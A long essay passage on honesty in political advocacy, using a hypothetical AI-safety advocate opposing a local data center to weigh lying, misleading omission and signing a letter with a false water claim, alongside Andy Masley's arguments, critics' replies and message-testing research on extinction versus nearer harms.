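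Saul makes an exception for special settings such as the witness box, according to Times Higher Education's *Lying, Misleading, & What is Said*. The exception makes sense because when a witness sticks to the literal truth, a lawyer can ask follow-up questions to find out the rest. Some counties also swear in people who speak about zoning cases. But a resident who speaks for two or three minutes at a hearing usually faces no questions, and her listeners have little chance to ask how much water the utility has. The difference between lying and misleading therefore matters less at the hearing than in court.

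In any case, the dispute is mostly about whether lying or misleading is worse. Someone who thinks lying is much worse can still object to Nora doing either when she could easily avoid both.

By Schwartzman's definition, Nora would be sincere, because she would believe every word she said. But he recognizes that sincerity isn't enough for honesty. He retells a story about Saint Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when he met his persecutors coming the other way. They asked where the traitor Athanasius was, and he replied "Not far away" and rowed past them. Schwartzman says the saint was sincere but lacked *candor*, which requires a speaker to disclose things as well as to believe what she says. Nora would lack candor for the same reason.

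A defender of Nora could say that everyone who speaks at a hearing chooses facts that help their side. The forum essay *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* argues that avoiding false statements is a weak test of honesty, because even people who say only true things tend to pick those that make them look good. But not every selection of facts is deceptive. The developer's engineer can talk about spare capacity and leave farmland to someone else without giving anyone a false belief about it.

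Nora could avoid misleading people by adding one sentence saying that the 146 million gallons would be 8 percent of what the utility sells now, and that the utility could supply them without drawing on the aquifer. If people are still alarmed, perhaps because they don't think a technology company should get that much of the river, their alarm is based on accurate information. She doubts the figure would alarm them with this context, which is why she was tempted to give it by itself.

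### Speaking only about bills

Nora could instead tell the board about the transmission line and say nothing about AI. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia, leaving something out isn't lying, because lying requires a statement. It might still be deception. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, as quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, includes in deception cases in which a person deliberately withholds information and someone draws a false conclusion as a result. He adds that in deliberate deception the speaker must want the other person to draw that conclusion. By his test, Nora's silence is deceptive if she hopes people will think she cares mainly about bills. It isn't if she leaves AI out because she has only two minutes, or because county rules tell the board to consider only local effects.

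Silence can also be a statement when people have agreed on what it means. The encyclopedia describes a California case in which a prospective juror did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court treated this as answering no and found him guilty of perjury. If Nora belonged to an organization with a position on AI, and the chair of the county board asked members of such organizations to raise a hand, keeping hers down would be a lie.

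Schwartzman gives an example close to Nora's situation. Three judges agree about who should win a case. One of them thinks two good legal reasons each justify the decision, and he prefers the one that would extend the law in a direction he likes. His two colleagues reject that reason. He therefore writes the court's opinion using only the reason all three accept and does not mention the one he finds more compelling.

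Schwartzman thinks this judge is sincere, because the judge believes that his published reason justifies the decision. The judge is also candid if candor means giving enough information to avoid knowingly misleading people about the decision, because the published reason is the court's reason. He isn't candid if it means disclosing everything he thinks is relevant, but Schwartzman doesn't assume that judges must meet that standard.

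The comparison helps Nora only if she thinks the effect on bills would be enough by itself to reject the campus. She can test this by imagining that AI posed no danger. If she would still vote against the campus because of the transmission line, she is in the judge's position. But if she would welcome the jobs and tax revenue and consider a few dollars a month a fair price for them, she would be urging the board to act on a reason she thinks is too weak.

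She thinks it plausible that bills will rise, so she can say that they may rise and that nobody has promised otherwise. If she says flatly that they will, she claims more than she believes. Shiffrin would call that a lie, because Shiffrin counts it as lying to assert something without qualification while being agnostic about whether it is true.

In an abstract reproduced in *Two papers on Public Reason* (2010), Schwartzman also defends a duty for ordinary citizens to be sincere when they justify their political decisions in public. He rejects a stricter principle that adds a demanding requirement about motives, and a looser one that requires sincerity only in private. It seems Nora would satisfy him if she believed that her point about bills was a good reason to vote no, even though a different reason brought her to the hearing. Fumagalli (2022), in *A more liberal public reason liberalism*,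 also criticizes rules about motives. He considers the view that citizens must have adequate secular reasons that justify the law and must also be motivated by adequate secular reasons, and he finds the second requirement untenable.

Rawls would let Nora mention AI but would not require her to. He allows citizens to bring their religious or philosophical doctrines into political debate at any time, provided they eventually offer political reasons that are sufficient without those doctrines. He thinks sharing such doctrines is sometimes wise. When people argue about public money for church schools, for instance, each side may come to doubt the other's loyalty to the constitution, and both can reassure each other by explaining how their deeper beliefs support it. The same advice would suit Nora if her neighbors began to wonder about her motives. But it is advice about building trust, and a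 person who ignores it hasn't necessarily deceived anyone.

### What a signature on the joint letter asserts

The campaign's full letter reads, "The campus will drain our wells. It will raise our electric bills. We ask the board to reject it." Nora agrees with the request, thinks the claim about bills is plausible, and believes the claim about wells is false. Whether signing would be a lie depends on what a signature means.

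If a signature means that the signer believes every sentence, Nora would be lying. If it means only that the signer supports the request at the end, Nora would be telling the truth. It could also mean that the signer supports the request and thinks the main reasons are sound, but doesn't vouch for every detail. Nora would still be misrepresenting her view then, because the wells are half of the letter's argument.

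A signature means whatever people customarily use it to mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan hold that a person asserts something only if she thinks the circumstances justify her listener in believing that she accepts it. By this test, Nora should ask what a board member would be justified in concluding about her views from her signature.

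How much officials can conclude from a signature depends on the document. Someone who signs a petition in a supermarket parking lot has often read little besides the heading, and officials know this, so they can conclude little more than that many people want the same decision. If named residents sign a short letter about "our wells", a board member could reasonably conclude that they own wells or have looked into the matter. If Nora were a hydrologist and put her job title after her name, he could reasonably conclude much more, and signing would be about as bad as making the claim at the microphone.

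Academic publishing offers a comparison, because papers often have several authors. Buckwalter, in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, argues that researchers should believe certain claims they publish. A co-author may not be able to vouch for every measurement a colleague made, but readers would feel cheated if she thought the paper's main finding was false. A similar rule would let Nora sign a long letter with one doubtful figure in an appendix, but not the campaign's letter.

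Judges often face this problem because they regularly join opinions that others wrote. According to Schwartzman, David Shapiro sees nothing deceptive in a majority opinion that says less than some of the judges would have said. Shapiro objects when a judge "writes or supports a statement he does not believe to be so". On this view, it doesn't matter that someone else wrote the sentence about the wells, because Nora would be supporting it.

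Other scholars are less strict about judicial candor. Schwartzman cites Stephen Ellmann, who studied how the Supreme Court reached unanimity in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against racial segregation in schools, and argues that judges do not always have to express exactly what they believe. Others defend strategic compromise on courts with several members, and some think a court may have to sacrifice candor to win public compliance with a controversial ruling. A campaign organizer could make a similar argument about a letter. Two hundred people will never agree on every sentence, and if each sent a separate version, the board would ignore most of them.

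The organizer is right that joint letters require compromise, and people who read them know it. But signers usually compromise by leaving out what some of them reject, as the judge in Schwartzman's example did when he dropped his favorite reason. The campaign has instead kept a claim that at least one signer thinks is false. Schwartzman accepts that extraordinary cases may justify an exception to judges' duty of sincerity, but he thinks they are rare.

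Nora also has other options before the hearing. She could ask the organizers to replace the first sentence with "The developer's filings do not protect our wells if its plans change", if that is true. She could offer to sign if they added a line saying that signers support the request for different reasons. If they refused both, she could write to the board herself. Each option would take a few emails, so it would be hard for her to claim that she had to sign the letter as it stood.

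### The case for keeping quiet, and the reply

The best defense of Nora's silence starts from the fact that an argument's merit doesn't depend on who makes it. If a developer's contract leaves other customers to pay for a $40 million transmission line, that is true whether the person pointing it out fears extinction, owns a rival site or doesn't want to look at a data center. The board can read the contract, and asking why Nora cares doesn't answer her point.

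People have never had to publish their motives to take part in politics either. Voters, for example, use a secret ballot. Rawls discusses the Virginia debate of 1784 and 1785 over whether to establish the Anglican Church. Patrick Henry's main argument for it was that Christian teaching improves morals and keeps the peace. James Madison replied that colonies without an established church, such as Pennsylvania, had prospered. Madison could answer Henry's argument without knowing how much of Henry's support came from his faith.

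A duty to declare motives would also be hard to fulfill, because people often have several and don't know which one led them to act. Schwartzman distinguishes saying what one believes from a stricter ideal, described by the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, of having no inner conflict or reservation. Meeting that ideal would require people to watch themselves constantly. The duty would be hardest on people with unpopular reasons, who might stay away from the hearing, and county officials would then hear fewer good arguments about electric bills.

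One objection is that some motives seem to matter however good the argument is. In *Motive Matters*, the political scientist Michael Neblo imagines someone who opposes affirmative action only because he dislikes black people. He might repeat a respectable argument about fairness, but Neblo doesn't think he is reasoning with his fellow citizens in the way Rawls had in mind. Nora, by contrast, is motivated by concern for everyone's survival, including her neighbors', and would have no reason to be ashamed if that came out. Neblo's example shows that a good argument does not always excuse the person who uses it, but not that every unstated motive is a fault.

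The stronger objection is that much of what people say at a hearing is testimony, which listeners have to take partly on trust. The board can check a contract clause that Nora reads aloud, but it can't easily check her statement that she went through 300 pages and found nothing to protect households. Listeners need to know how hard she looked, and her motive is evidence about that.

Suppose a board member thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the campus will raise bills. He assumes that Nora cares only about bills, and that someone like that would speak against the campus 80 percent of the time if it would raise bills and 20 percent of the time if it wouldn't. On those assumptions, when he hears her speak against it, his estimate should rise to 80 percent. But Nora would oppose the campus either way, so her opposition is not evidence about bills, and his estimate should have stayed at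 50 percent.

This exaggerates the problem, since Nora would not bring up bills unless she found the claim plausible, so he learns something from her choice of argument. She can also reduce the problem by pointing to documents instead of relying on her reputation as a careful neighbor. The more she asks people to trust her judgment, the more reason she has to tell them why she opposes the campus.

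Knowing one another's motives also helps allies predict who would accept a settlement, and Nora would not accept one. Some recent work on Rawls treats this as a problem of assurance. According to the abstract of *When Public Reason Fails Us*, people with a sense of justice will do right by others only if they are reasonably sure that others will do the same. *Public Reason's Chaos Theorem* argues that hearing someone give public reasons doesn't provide that assurance, because people can often find public reasons for whatever suits their private interests. Nora's neighbors would therefore learn little about her motives from a good speech about transmission costs.

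Nora has a much stronger duty to tell the campaign's organizing committee that no settlement would satisfy her than to tell the board, even though her speech to the board is more public. Committee members share information with her and decide with her when to settle. If she helped choose their negotiating demands without telling them, they would be relying on a belief about her that she knew was false. Board members only hear her argument, check what they can and vote.

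Keeping quiet about AI risk at the hearing can still damage Nora later. Matthew Chrisman's *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate* (2022) argues that sincerity isn't the only ideal that matters in political debate. Several of the complaints he lists, such as flip-flopping and talking out of both sides of one's mouth, are about whether a person's public statements fit together. Suppose Nora writes online that data centers must be stopped because AI might kill everyone, and then speaks at the hearing as though only bills mattered. Even if every sentence were sincere, a neighbor who came across both statements would still feel that she had been hiding something.

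### Giving the AI reason

Nora could tell the board: "I'm here mainly because I think advanced AI could get out of human control, and this campus would help build it. I don't think our wells are in danger. I do think our bills may go up, because nobody has agreed to pay for the new line. Please vote no." She would be sincere in Schwartzman's sense and candid in both of his senses. She wouldn't be lying or misleading anyone, so the dispute between Saul and Saul's critics would not apply.

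Rawls's conditions would allow this. In what he calls *declaration*, people set out their own religious or philosophical doctrine, without expecting others to share it, and show how it leads them to support fair political principles. Nora's reason for opposing the campus is easier to offer in public than a religious doctrine because it depends on a prediction about a technology, which others can dispute with evidence, and on the value of staying alive, which nearly everyone accepts. If the board finds the prediction too uncertain to be persuasive, it can still weigh her local reason separately.

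She also doesn't need her neighbors to agree with her about AI. Paul Billingham's *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* defends the view that a law can be justified to different people by different reasons. Most political liberals, in the tradition Rawls founded, want reasons that everyone can accept. Billingham's view suits a hearing well, since the farmer who opposes the campus because of his land and the retiree who opposes it because of her bills already disagree about why the board should vote no.

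Nora may do all of this, but she doesn't have to. She could give her AI reason and say nothing about the wells, since speaking about one subject doesn't mean endorsing what others have said about another. She would have to give her view on the wells if the board asked, or if people were likely to assume that she agreed with the campaign about them, for instance because it had introduced her as its spokesperson.

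If Nora disagrees in public, the developer's lawyer could quote her as an opponent who admits that the water is safe, and the board might then doubt the campaign's sound claim about the transmission line. She can make this less likely by taking the filings to the organizers a week before the hearing, so that they can drop the water claim. If they keep it, the lawyer will probably bring the utility's figures to the hearing anyway.

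## Andy Masley's refusal to use the water argument

Andy Masley, a writer who disputes exaggerated claims about data centers, shares two beliefs with the fictional Nora. He thinks the usual water argument is wrong, and he fears advanced AI. Readers often ask him why he doesn't go along with the water claims for the sake of AI safety. He answered in a long blog post in the summer of 2026, warning that his opinions were "not-super-confident".

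Masley used to direct the effective altruism group in Washington and is now an independent writer. According to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, effective altruism is a loosely defined movement whose members use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Preventing global catastrophes is one of its main causes.

Masley became interested in the subject when people at parties told him that chatbots were terrible for the environment because each question used as much energy as ten Google searches, which he thought was almost nothing. At first he accepted that the data centers themselves did serious harm, and he changed his mind months later. Shortly before he found the mistake in *Empire of AI*, he decided to pause his writing about data centers because he couldn't tell whether the writing was good for the world. He now suspects that the backlash is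 neutral or somewhat harmful for AI safety.

Nora wants to stop the campus, but Masley mostly doesn't share that aim. He thinks residents who knew all the drawbacks and benefits would usually let a data center be built. In the Faster, Please! interview *A deep-dive on data centers*, he guessed that most places would accept the trade-offs if they were described without the words "data center". He therefore gives up little by refusing the water argument. His reasons may be good, but his refusal is weak evidence that they would persuade someone who badly wanted the campaign to win to do the same.

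### His reasons, and which of them are about honesty

Some of Masley's reasons are about honesty, or what advocates owe the people they talk to, and others are about strategy, because he predicts that false claims would backfire. One way to tell them apart is that only the honesty reasons would still count against a false claim about water if it worked perfectly and nobody ever found out.

Masley's first argument is that false statistics trick people into positions they might otherwise refuse. He imagines someone in the 1930s who hears that physicists have discovered the neutron and realizes that nuclear weapons may follow. That person could win supporters with emotional tricks, but those supporters would not have agreed to the actual cause. Likewise, a resident who votes against a data center because she expects her well to run dry hasn't agreed to slow down AI, and she might think slowing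 it down is foolish. The argument is about honesty because she has been deceived even if she never finds out.

Masley also predicts that, in the 1930s example, other groups would have reasons to use tricks of their own, the public would split into camps that no longer talked to each other, and people would be too loyal to their camps to adjust when the weapons arrived. This part of his argument is about strategy, but for society as a whole rather than for one movement.

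His second argument is that extreme beliefs about the future do not entitle people to break ordinary rules. He thinks every view about advanced AI is extreme, including the view that it will turn out well, because all of them imply enormous changes. People with rival extreme views can debate only if neither side treats its view as permission to lie about simple things. This is also a reason to value honesty itself, because an advocate who lies without being caught still takes advantage of opponents who don't lie. Berstler similarly argues that liars benefit from a practice of truthfulness without doing their part. Masley also thinks that breaking the rules makes people suspect that advocates adopted their beliefs as an excuse to do so, but that would happen only if they were caught.

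Andy Masley explains in the podcast interview *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley 2026) why he objects to some arguments even when their figures are right. Suppose Catholic environmentalists discovered that Protestant churches use a lot of energy and demanded that they close. Their figures might be accurate, but their demand would depend on an undefended belief that Protestant worship has no value. Masley doesn't mind people saying that they hate AI and want less of it, but he objects when they present that judgment as a finding about the climate. By this standard, an advocate who complains about a data center's emissions mainly because she thinks AI is dangerous should say that this is her reason.

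The third argument is that people who make startling claims need a record of accuracy. The idea that AI could end civilization sounds to many people like science fiction or a marketing trick. Most listeners can't check it, but they can check a claim about water, and they will judge the warning about AI partly by whether the water claim is accurate. Masley says the most painful sentence he heard in 2025 came from a panelist who asked whether effective altruists were just hopping on the AI bandwagon. He had been worried about AI since 2016, and people had sneered at him for it. He wants AI safety advocates to correct false claims partly so that the public can tell the advocates apart from people who are angry at AI in general.

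This reason is strategic, because a false claim damages a reputation only if someone discovers it. Masley also offers little evidence that the public rewards accuracy. One sympathetic reader commented under the essay that it was hard to argue the public does, since people make things up about effective altruists anyway.

Masley also expects bad arguments to attract careless supporters. AI safety requires judgment under great uncertainty, and a movement that grows by spreading claims its own members know to be false will fill up with people who don't check them. He doesn't want to shun anyone who once believed the water statistics, but he objects to recruiting people with those statistics. This objection is also strategic, since it concerns the quality of the movement.

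Masley's remaining argument about false statistics is that believing AI is wasteful encourages people to believe it is useless. Critics disagree about whether AI is dangerous because it is very capable or because it is very stupid. Masley thinks it is hard to believe both that a chatbot's answer wastes energy and that the chatbot is doing something shockingly powerful. People who think chatbots waste energy may avoid them and never see how quickly they improve, which he considers the easiest argument for taking the risks seriously. He bases this prediction mostly on his own conversations. Annenberg found that heavy users of AI oppose local data centers about as often as people who never use it, which is some evidence against his prediction.

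The essay contains several other strategic reasons, which would apply even if every claim about water were true:

- Companies train their most dangerous systems at perhaps a dozen campuses, and as far as Masley knows no local campaign has blocked one of those. Bans elsewhere mostly make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users.
- The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that if one state banned data centers for a year, it would delay AI progress by 5 to 10 hours, even if companies built none of the blocked projects elsewhere.
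- Voters may see a politician who bans data centers as tougher on AI than one who regulates the models, and lose interest in the second kind of law.

Masley doesn't accuse other AI safety advocates of spreading the false claims. To his knowledge no AI safety group does so, and most of the advocates he knows will explain what is wrong with the water claims if asked. He says nobody senior in AI safety or effective altruism has ever asked him to keep quiet in order to slow AI down. But this is only his account, and an organizer who planned to use bad statistics would be unlikely to tell the best-known critic of those statistics. Advocates can also spread false claims because they believe them. An AI safety researcher who commented on Masley's blog had assumed the claims about data centers were mostly correct until reading his posts.

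### An older and stricter demand for honesty

In October 2023 Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. The essay was about people in AI safety who privately believed that all progress toward AI as capable as humans should stop, but publicly supported milder policies because a ban seemed unrealistic. The main example was "responsible scaling policies", in which a company promises to add safeguards as its systems become more capable. Leahy and Alfour thought public support for these policies had convinced politicians that few experts wanted a halt.

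They asked whether people who believed honesty increased the danger should still be honest. "The answer is YES", they wrote. Their reasons were mostly about consequences: lies hurt potential allies the liar never thinks of, subordinates copy their leaders, and by 2023 people could discuss extinction in public without seeming strange. They thought people who expected lying to reduce the risk had probably miscalculated, so they weren't asking anyone to accept a greater risk of extinction for the sake of a rule.

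Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, made a more general version of this argument in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He thought evolution had made people good at sincerely believing that they should break a rule to help their group when breaking it would really help themselves. If that is right, someone convinced that a lie would save the world should treat that conviction as weak evidence that it would. Yudkowsky allowed that a mind without this flaw might reason differently. Masley is similarly suspicious of himself and admits that he may believe the backlash is bad for safety because it would be convenient for him.

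Masley wants advocates to stop using claims they know are false. Leahy and Gabe demand more. They say hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leads other people to believe something false. Nora's speech about electric bills could be a lie by that definition, even though every sentence in it was true, because her neighbors would predictably assume that bills were her main concern.

The most popular comment on their essay rejected the definition. The commenter agreed that hiding one's beliefs in this way is misleading, but pointed out that most people don't call it lying. He also thought campaigning for a second-best policy could be honest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, as long as he doesn't pretend that $15 is his ideal. Another commenter feared that the standard would lead people to mistake genuine disagreement for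 dishonesty, since many who hadn't called for a halt may not have wanted one.

Both objections seem right, and the second matters for data center campaigns. An AI safety advocate who speaks only about bills may care most about bills that evening. But a third commenter gave an example where the stricter view is more persuasive. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an old statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then turned to jobs, and Altman's answer was about jobs too. Another witness, Gary Marcus, told the senators that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Asked again, Altman said he feared causing significant harm to the world.

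Altman replaced a frightening and unusual concern with a familiar one, much as an AI safety advocate does by talking about water. But he was answering a question about his own fears. A resident who volunteers a point about a transmission line has made no claim about her own fears, so she omits less by not mentioning them than he did.

### If extinction is at stake

An AI safety advocate could accept everything Masley says about honesty and still think a misleading water figure is a minor harm compared with extinction. Most people would lie to a murderer about where his victim was hiding, and that lie saves one life. Leahy and Gabe think there is a more than 10 percent chance that everyone dies unless AI progress stops, which is equivalent to over 800 million expected deaths. An exaggerated number in a county hearing deprives the neighbors of only some tax revenue and a few jobs.

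Even a tiny effect would seem to justify the false claim. Suppose Nora's claim about the wells makes a no vote one percentage point more likely, and a no vote lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten million. With 8 billion people alive, making the claim saves eight lives on average, not counting future generations. The campaign will probably make the claim whether she does or not, and the developer's side has misleading figures of its own. If she refuses and the data center is built, her neighbors could fairly ask whether she cared more about her own record of honesty than about their survival.

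This is a serious argument, and since few people believe lying is always wrong, it needs another reply. High stakes increase the harm a lie can do as well as the good. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a reporter finds out what Nora really believed about the wells, and that the story would make people slightly less willing to listen to warnings about AI, raising the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million. On average, that would kill eight people, as many as the lie was supposed to save. Nobody can estimate either number to within a factor of ten, so she can't use the calculation to decide whether to lie. That leaves her with the ordinary reasons for telling the truth, which don't depend on such guesses.

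The benefit may also be close to zero. If Narayanan's estimate is roughly right, one rejected campus delays AI by far less than a day. Companies can build elsewhere, and the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* says that engineers can improve AI systems without more computing power. In *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool*, a forum discussion about learning from residents who fight local development, one participant objected that zoning rules price out the poor, while AI companies would simply pay more.

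But a reply that depends on the campaigns being ineffective could become outdated. The campaigns won nearly every ballot measure in November 2026, and a federal moratorium bill already exists. Masley concedes that he could be badly wrong if the backlash led to a national moratorium with strict export controls, which he thinks might be good policy. If Narayanan's estimate could simply be multiplied, one-year bans in all fifty states would delay AI by only ten to twenty days, but it probably can't, because data centers are concentrated in a few states. A ban lasting many years would matter more. An advocate who thought a false water figure would decide a national vote would have a much stronger argument than Nora has.

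Even then, the lie would deceive the wrong people. The murderer at the door has no right to the information and wants it in order to kill, whereas Nora's neighbors want to know about their wells so that they can decide what happens to their county. The lie would also harm them if the campus would have been good for them.

I expect Masley's point about rival extreme beliefs to persuade people who find the other replies too convenient, because it doesn't assume that the lie would fail. Cancer kills roughly 10 million people a year. Suppose the developer's engineer sincerely believes that the campus will help AI find a cure one day sooner. By his arithmetic he would save about 27,000 lives, far more than Nora's eight, so he would have a better excuse for lying about the noise than she has for lying about water. Neither the board nor the residents could then believe anything that either of them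 said. If Nora wants the engineer to tell the truth about noise despite what he believes about AI, she should tell the truth about water too.

If one false sentence were certain to prevent extinction and nothing else would, few people would tell Nora to stay honest. At the hearing she has no such certainty, and she can make a true argument about the transmission line or give her real reason.

### What honest advocates disagree about

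AI safety advocates who want to join the backlash against data centers don't usually ask anyone to lie. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a forum post by someone who had worked to elect a candidate favoring AI regulation, argued that people worried about AI "may be better off allying with" opponents of data centers than praising data centers while trying to persuade those opponents to support technical regulation. The writer doesn't consider a moratorium good policy but would tolerate parts of one in exchange for influence over it. For example, a county ban could include a clause against AI companies releasing untested models there. The county might be unable to enforce it, but residents would start asking what an untested model is.

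An advocate could do this openly. It is harder to say whether she should benefit from fears she thinks are mistaken, since some of the alliance's strength comes from people who believe data centers will take their water. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* similarly argues for using public anger even when people express it imprecisely, and suggests that AI safety advocates may have to give up some control of their message. Giving up control is reasonable if it means working with people who give other reasons, but less reasonable if it means leaving allies with false beliefs that advocates could easily correct.

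Masley has spent a year and a half publicly rebutting the water argument. His honesty arguments justify refusing to repeat a false claim, but they don't require anyone to rebut it in public. He justifies the rebuttals with strategic arguments and his view that the campaigns are mistaken about what is good for their towns. An advocate who rejected both of these reasons could refuse to use the water argument, correct it when asked, and still campaign for a moratorium.

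Public rebuttals can also make the warnings about AI less believable. A participant in the forum discussion *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety* thought most people go from "it might kill everyone" to "shut it down", and rightly distrust anyone who accepts the first without the second. Someone who says that AI might end civilization and that local data centers are mostly fine can sound as if he doesn't believe the warning. Masley's explanation is that blocking local projects doesn't make AI safer, but it takes him a long essay to give it.

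### Ketan Joshi's criticism

The most detailed criticism of Masley comes from Joshi, who accepts nearly all of Masley's facts. In the spring of 2026, Joshi responded in *The exact wrong lesson to learn from data centre infrasound fears* to Masley's 20,000-word rebuttal of a video by Benn Jordan. The video claimed that data centers make people ill by emitting infrasound, which is sound too low for people to hear. Joshi also criticizes Masley for calling the water issue "fake", but he wrote before the essay on AI safety and wasn't answering its arguments.

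Joshi worked in the Australian wind industry when people began to blame wind turbines for headaches and sleeplessness. He spent years mocking the claim and now thinks he missed the point. By his account, activists who spread the health scare succeeded only where developers had already angered the community. Where the developer consulted residents and shared the profits, residents were sometimes hostile to the activists. He reports that refuting the claim, even with government health studies, did little to end the scare, but an independent commissioner and fairer treatment by developers helped.

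On this view, false claims about data centers are partly a symptom of resentment. Residents who feel that a company has pushed them around look for a complaint that officials will take seriously, and health or water sounds more respectable than resentment. Refuting only the complaint gives the company an excuse to ignore the resentment. Joshi says Altman has already repeated Masley's claim that the water issue is fake, and that Anthropic cites Masley's posts instead of disclosing how much energy and water it uses.

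Masley has acknowledged some of the harms of data centers. In his interview with Bateman, he calls the air pollution from Elon Musk's data center unacceptable and sympathizes with residents of Ashburn, Virginia, who live with the noise of gas turbines. The description of his AI Summer interview, *Andy Masley on the data center backlash* (2026), mentions a worry that distorted debate will produce overreaching laws instead of sensible rules on construction runoff and on-site gas plants. A county that focuses on water when it has plenty may overlook the harm from gas turbines.

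Joshi replies that Masley treats these as a few bad projects and never blames the companies' frantic overbuilding. Whether that is fair depends mostly on how common the bad projects are, which nobody has measured well. Joshi's own evidence also comes from the wind industry, which he thinks was easier to reform. He doubts that AI companies would ever share benefits and decisions with communities as the better wind developers did, so correcting Masley's emphasis wouldn't solve the problem.

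Joshi doesn't defend the false claims, and he thinks Jordan's video was probably counterproductive because people who expect a machine to make them ill sometimes feel ill near it. He objects to which true things Masley chooses to emphasize. People could make the same objection to Nora if she cited the 146 million gallons but left out the utility's spare capacity. Critics of the water argument can answer this objection by acknowledging the legitimate grievance when they correct the false claims. For example, they could say that the wells are safe and that the developer should have published its water contract without being asked.

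### Who pays for his work

Masley says on his website that he has a grant from Coefficient Giving. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, the organization was formerly called Open Philanthropy and gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It began working on AI safety years before most other funders. In 2023, Leahy and Gabe accused people in its circle of hiding how badly they wanted AI progress to stop.

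A reader who agreed with Masley about resource use credited him with disclosing the money but still objected to it. The reader pointed to the Facebook fortune and to Coefficient Giving's links with Anthropic through Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving and is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. The reader wrote that if AI goes well, Masley's social group will be about to take over the world, and everyone outside it has reason to feel threatened. Masley replied that effective altruists would probably lose influence in that future, as most powerful groups did in the industrial revolution. His reply answered the worry about power but did not address the objection to the money.

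It is unclear what the funding shows about the funder's motives. A funder that wanted to slow AI would have reason to leave the water argument unchallenged, so paying its best-known critic would be odd for a group secretly promoting the backlash. A funder whose fortune comes from Facebook might welcome the criticism, since Facebook's parent company builds data centers. Neither motive affects whether Masley's calculations are right, and readers can check his numbers against public sources, though they can't easily check which subjects he has decided not to write about. His grant is a good reason to look for such omissions, and his mistaken figure for Maricopa County is a good reason to check his numbers too.

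## Message tests that favor nearer harms over extinction

An AI safety advocate who gives up the water argument, as Masley wants, still has to decide which of her other concerns to mention first. Two organizations that study how to win public support for AI rules have tested messages about different AI harms. Warnings about human extinction came last in both tests, while people responded best to jobs and children in one and to the environment in the other. These results help explain why an advocate might talk about local harms and leave out the danger that worries her most.

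### Jobs and children against extinction

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which researches public attitudes to AI's risks, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment, but 60 percent worried about how it would affect relationships and 57 percent about how it would affect jobs. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, conclude that most people see AI as one of several pressures making their lives less secure, and that campaigners should start from those pressures.

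They then worked with Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, to test 18 messages on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. There were three messages each about extinction, jobs, children, inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Respondents saw four messages at a time, 15 times, and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message scored zero if people picked it as most likely about as often as least likely. Messages about jobs had the highest average score, those about children also did well, those about weapons did modestly and those about extinction came last.

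*Maximum difference scaling* forces people to choose between messages, whereas on a rating scale they can call everything important. But the scores only show how a message compares with the others on the list. Suppose a jobs message would persuade 40 percent of people to sign a petition and an extinction message would persuade 30 percent. Respondents would tend to pick the extinction message as the weaker of the two, so it would score badly even though it would persuade nearly a third of people.

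Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that it did worst "across all demographics". With only three messages per theme, one badly written message could lower a theme's score. Mental health scored poorly mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero.

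Participants in the test also didn't have to act on any message. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely thought of them as a political matter, and many felt it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore do best in the test and still lead few people to write to Congress.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern catastrophic risk, but they did better than those about extinction, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This result is more encouraging for advocates who worry that someone will use AI to design a pathogen. Trippenbach and colleagues think news about global security may have raised the scores.

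### Why extinction might do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble engaging with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. All three explanations come from research on other subjects, and the team acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that they apply to AI.

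Some of the team's own examples are hard to reconcile with these explanations. The team lists *The Day After*, a 1983 drama about nuclear war, and *An Inconvenient Truth*, a 2006 documentary about climate change, among the films that mobilized the public. They explain the first by noting that many people in 1983 still remembered bombed cities. That is plausible, but hardly anyone in 2006 had a comparable memory of climate change. People can apparently act on a distant or unfamiliar danger when somebody shows them what it would look like.

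Legislators may also respond differently from the general public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum essay by a technology founder, argues that campaigners should lead with nearer harms. But it also reports that ControlAI, a campaign group with three full-time staff, used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures. The founder thinks this work is critical but won't bring out crowds.

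The same essay reports from Seismic's survey that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, even as warnings about extinction increased. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same survey, among others, but describe such concern as steady at around 60 percent. The figures may come from different questions, but the discrepancy is a good reason not to conclude that the warnings backfired.

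### Social Change Lab's randomized trial

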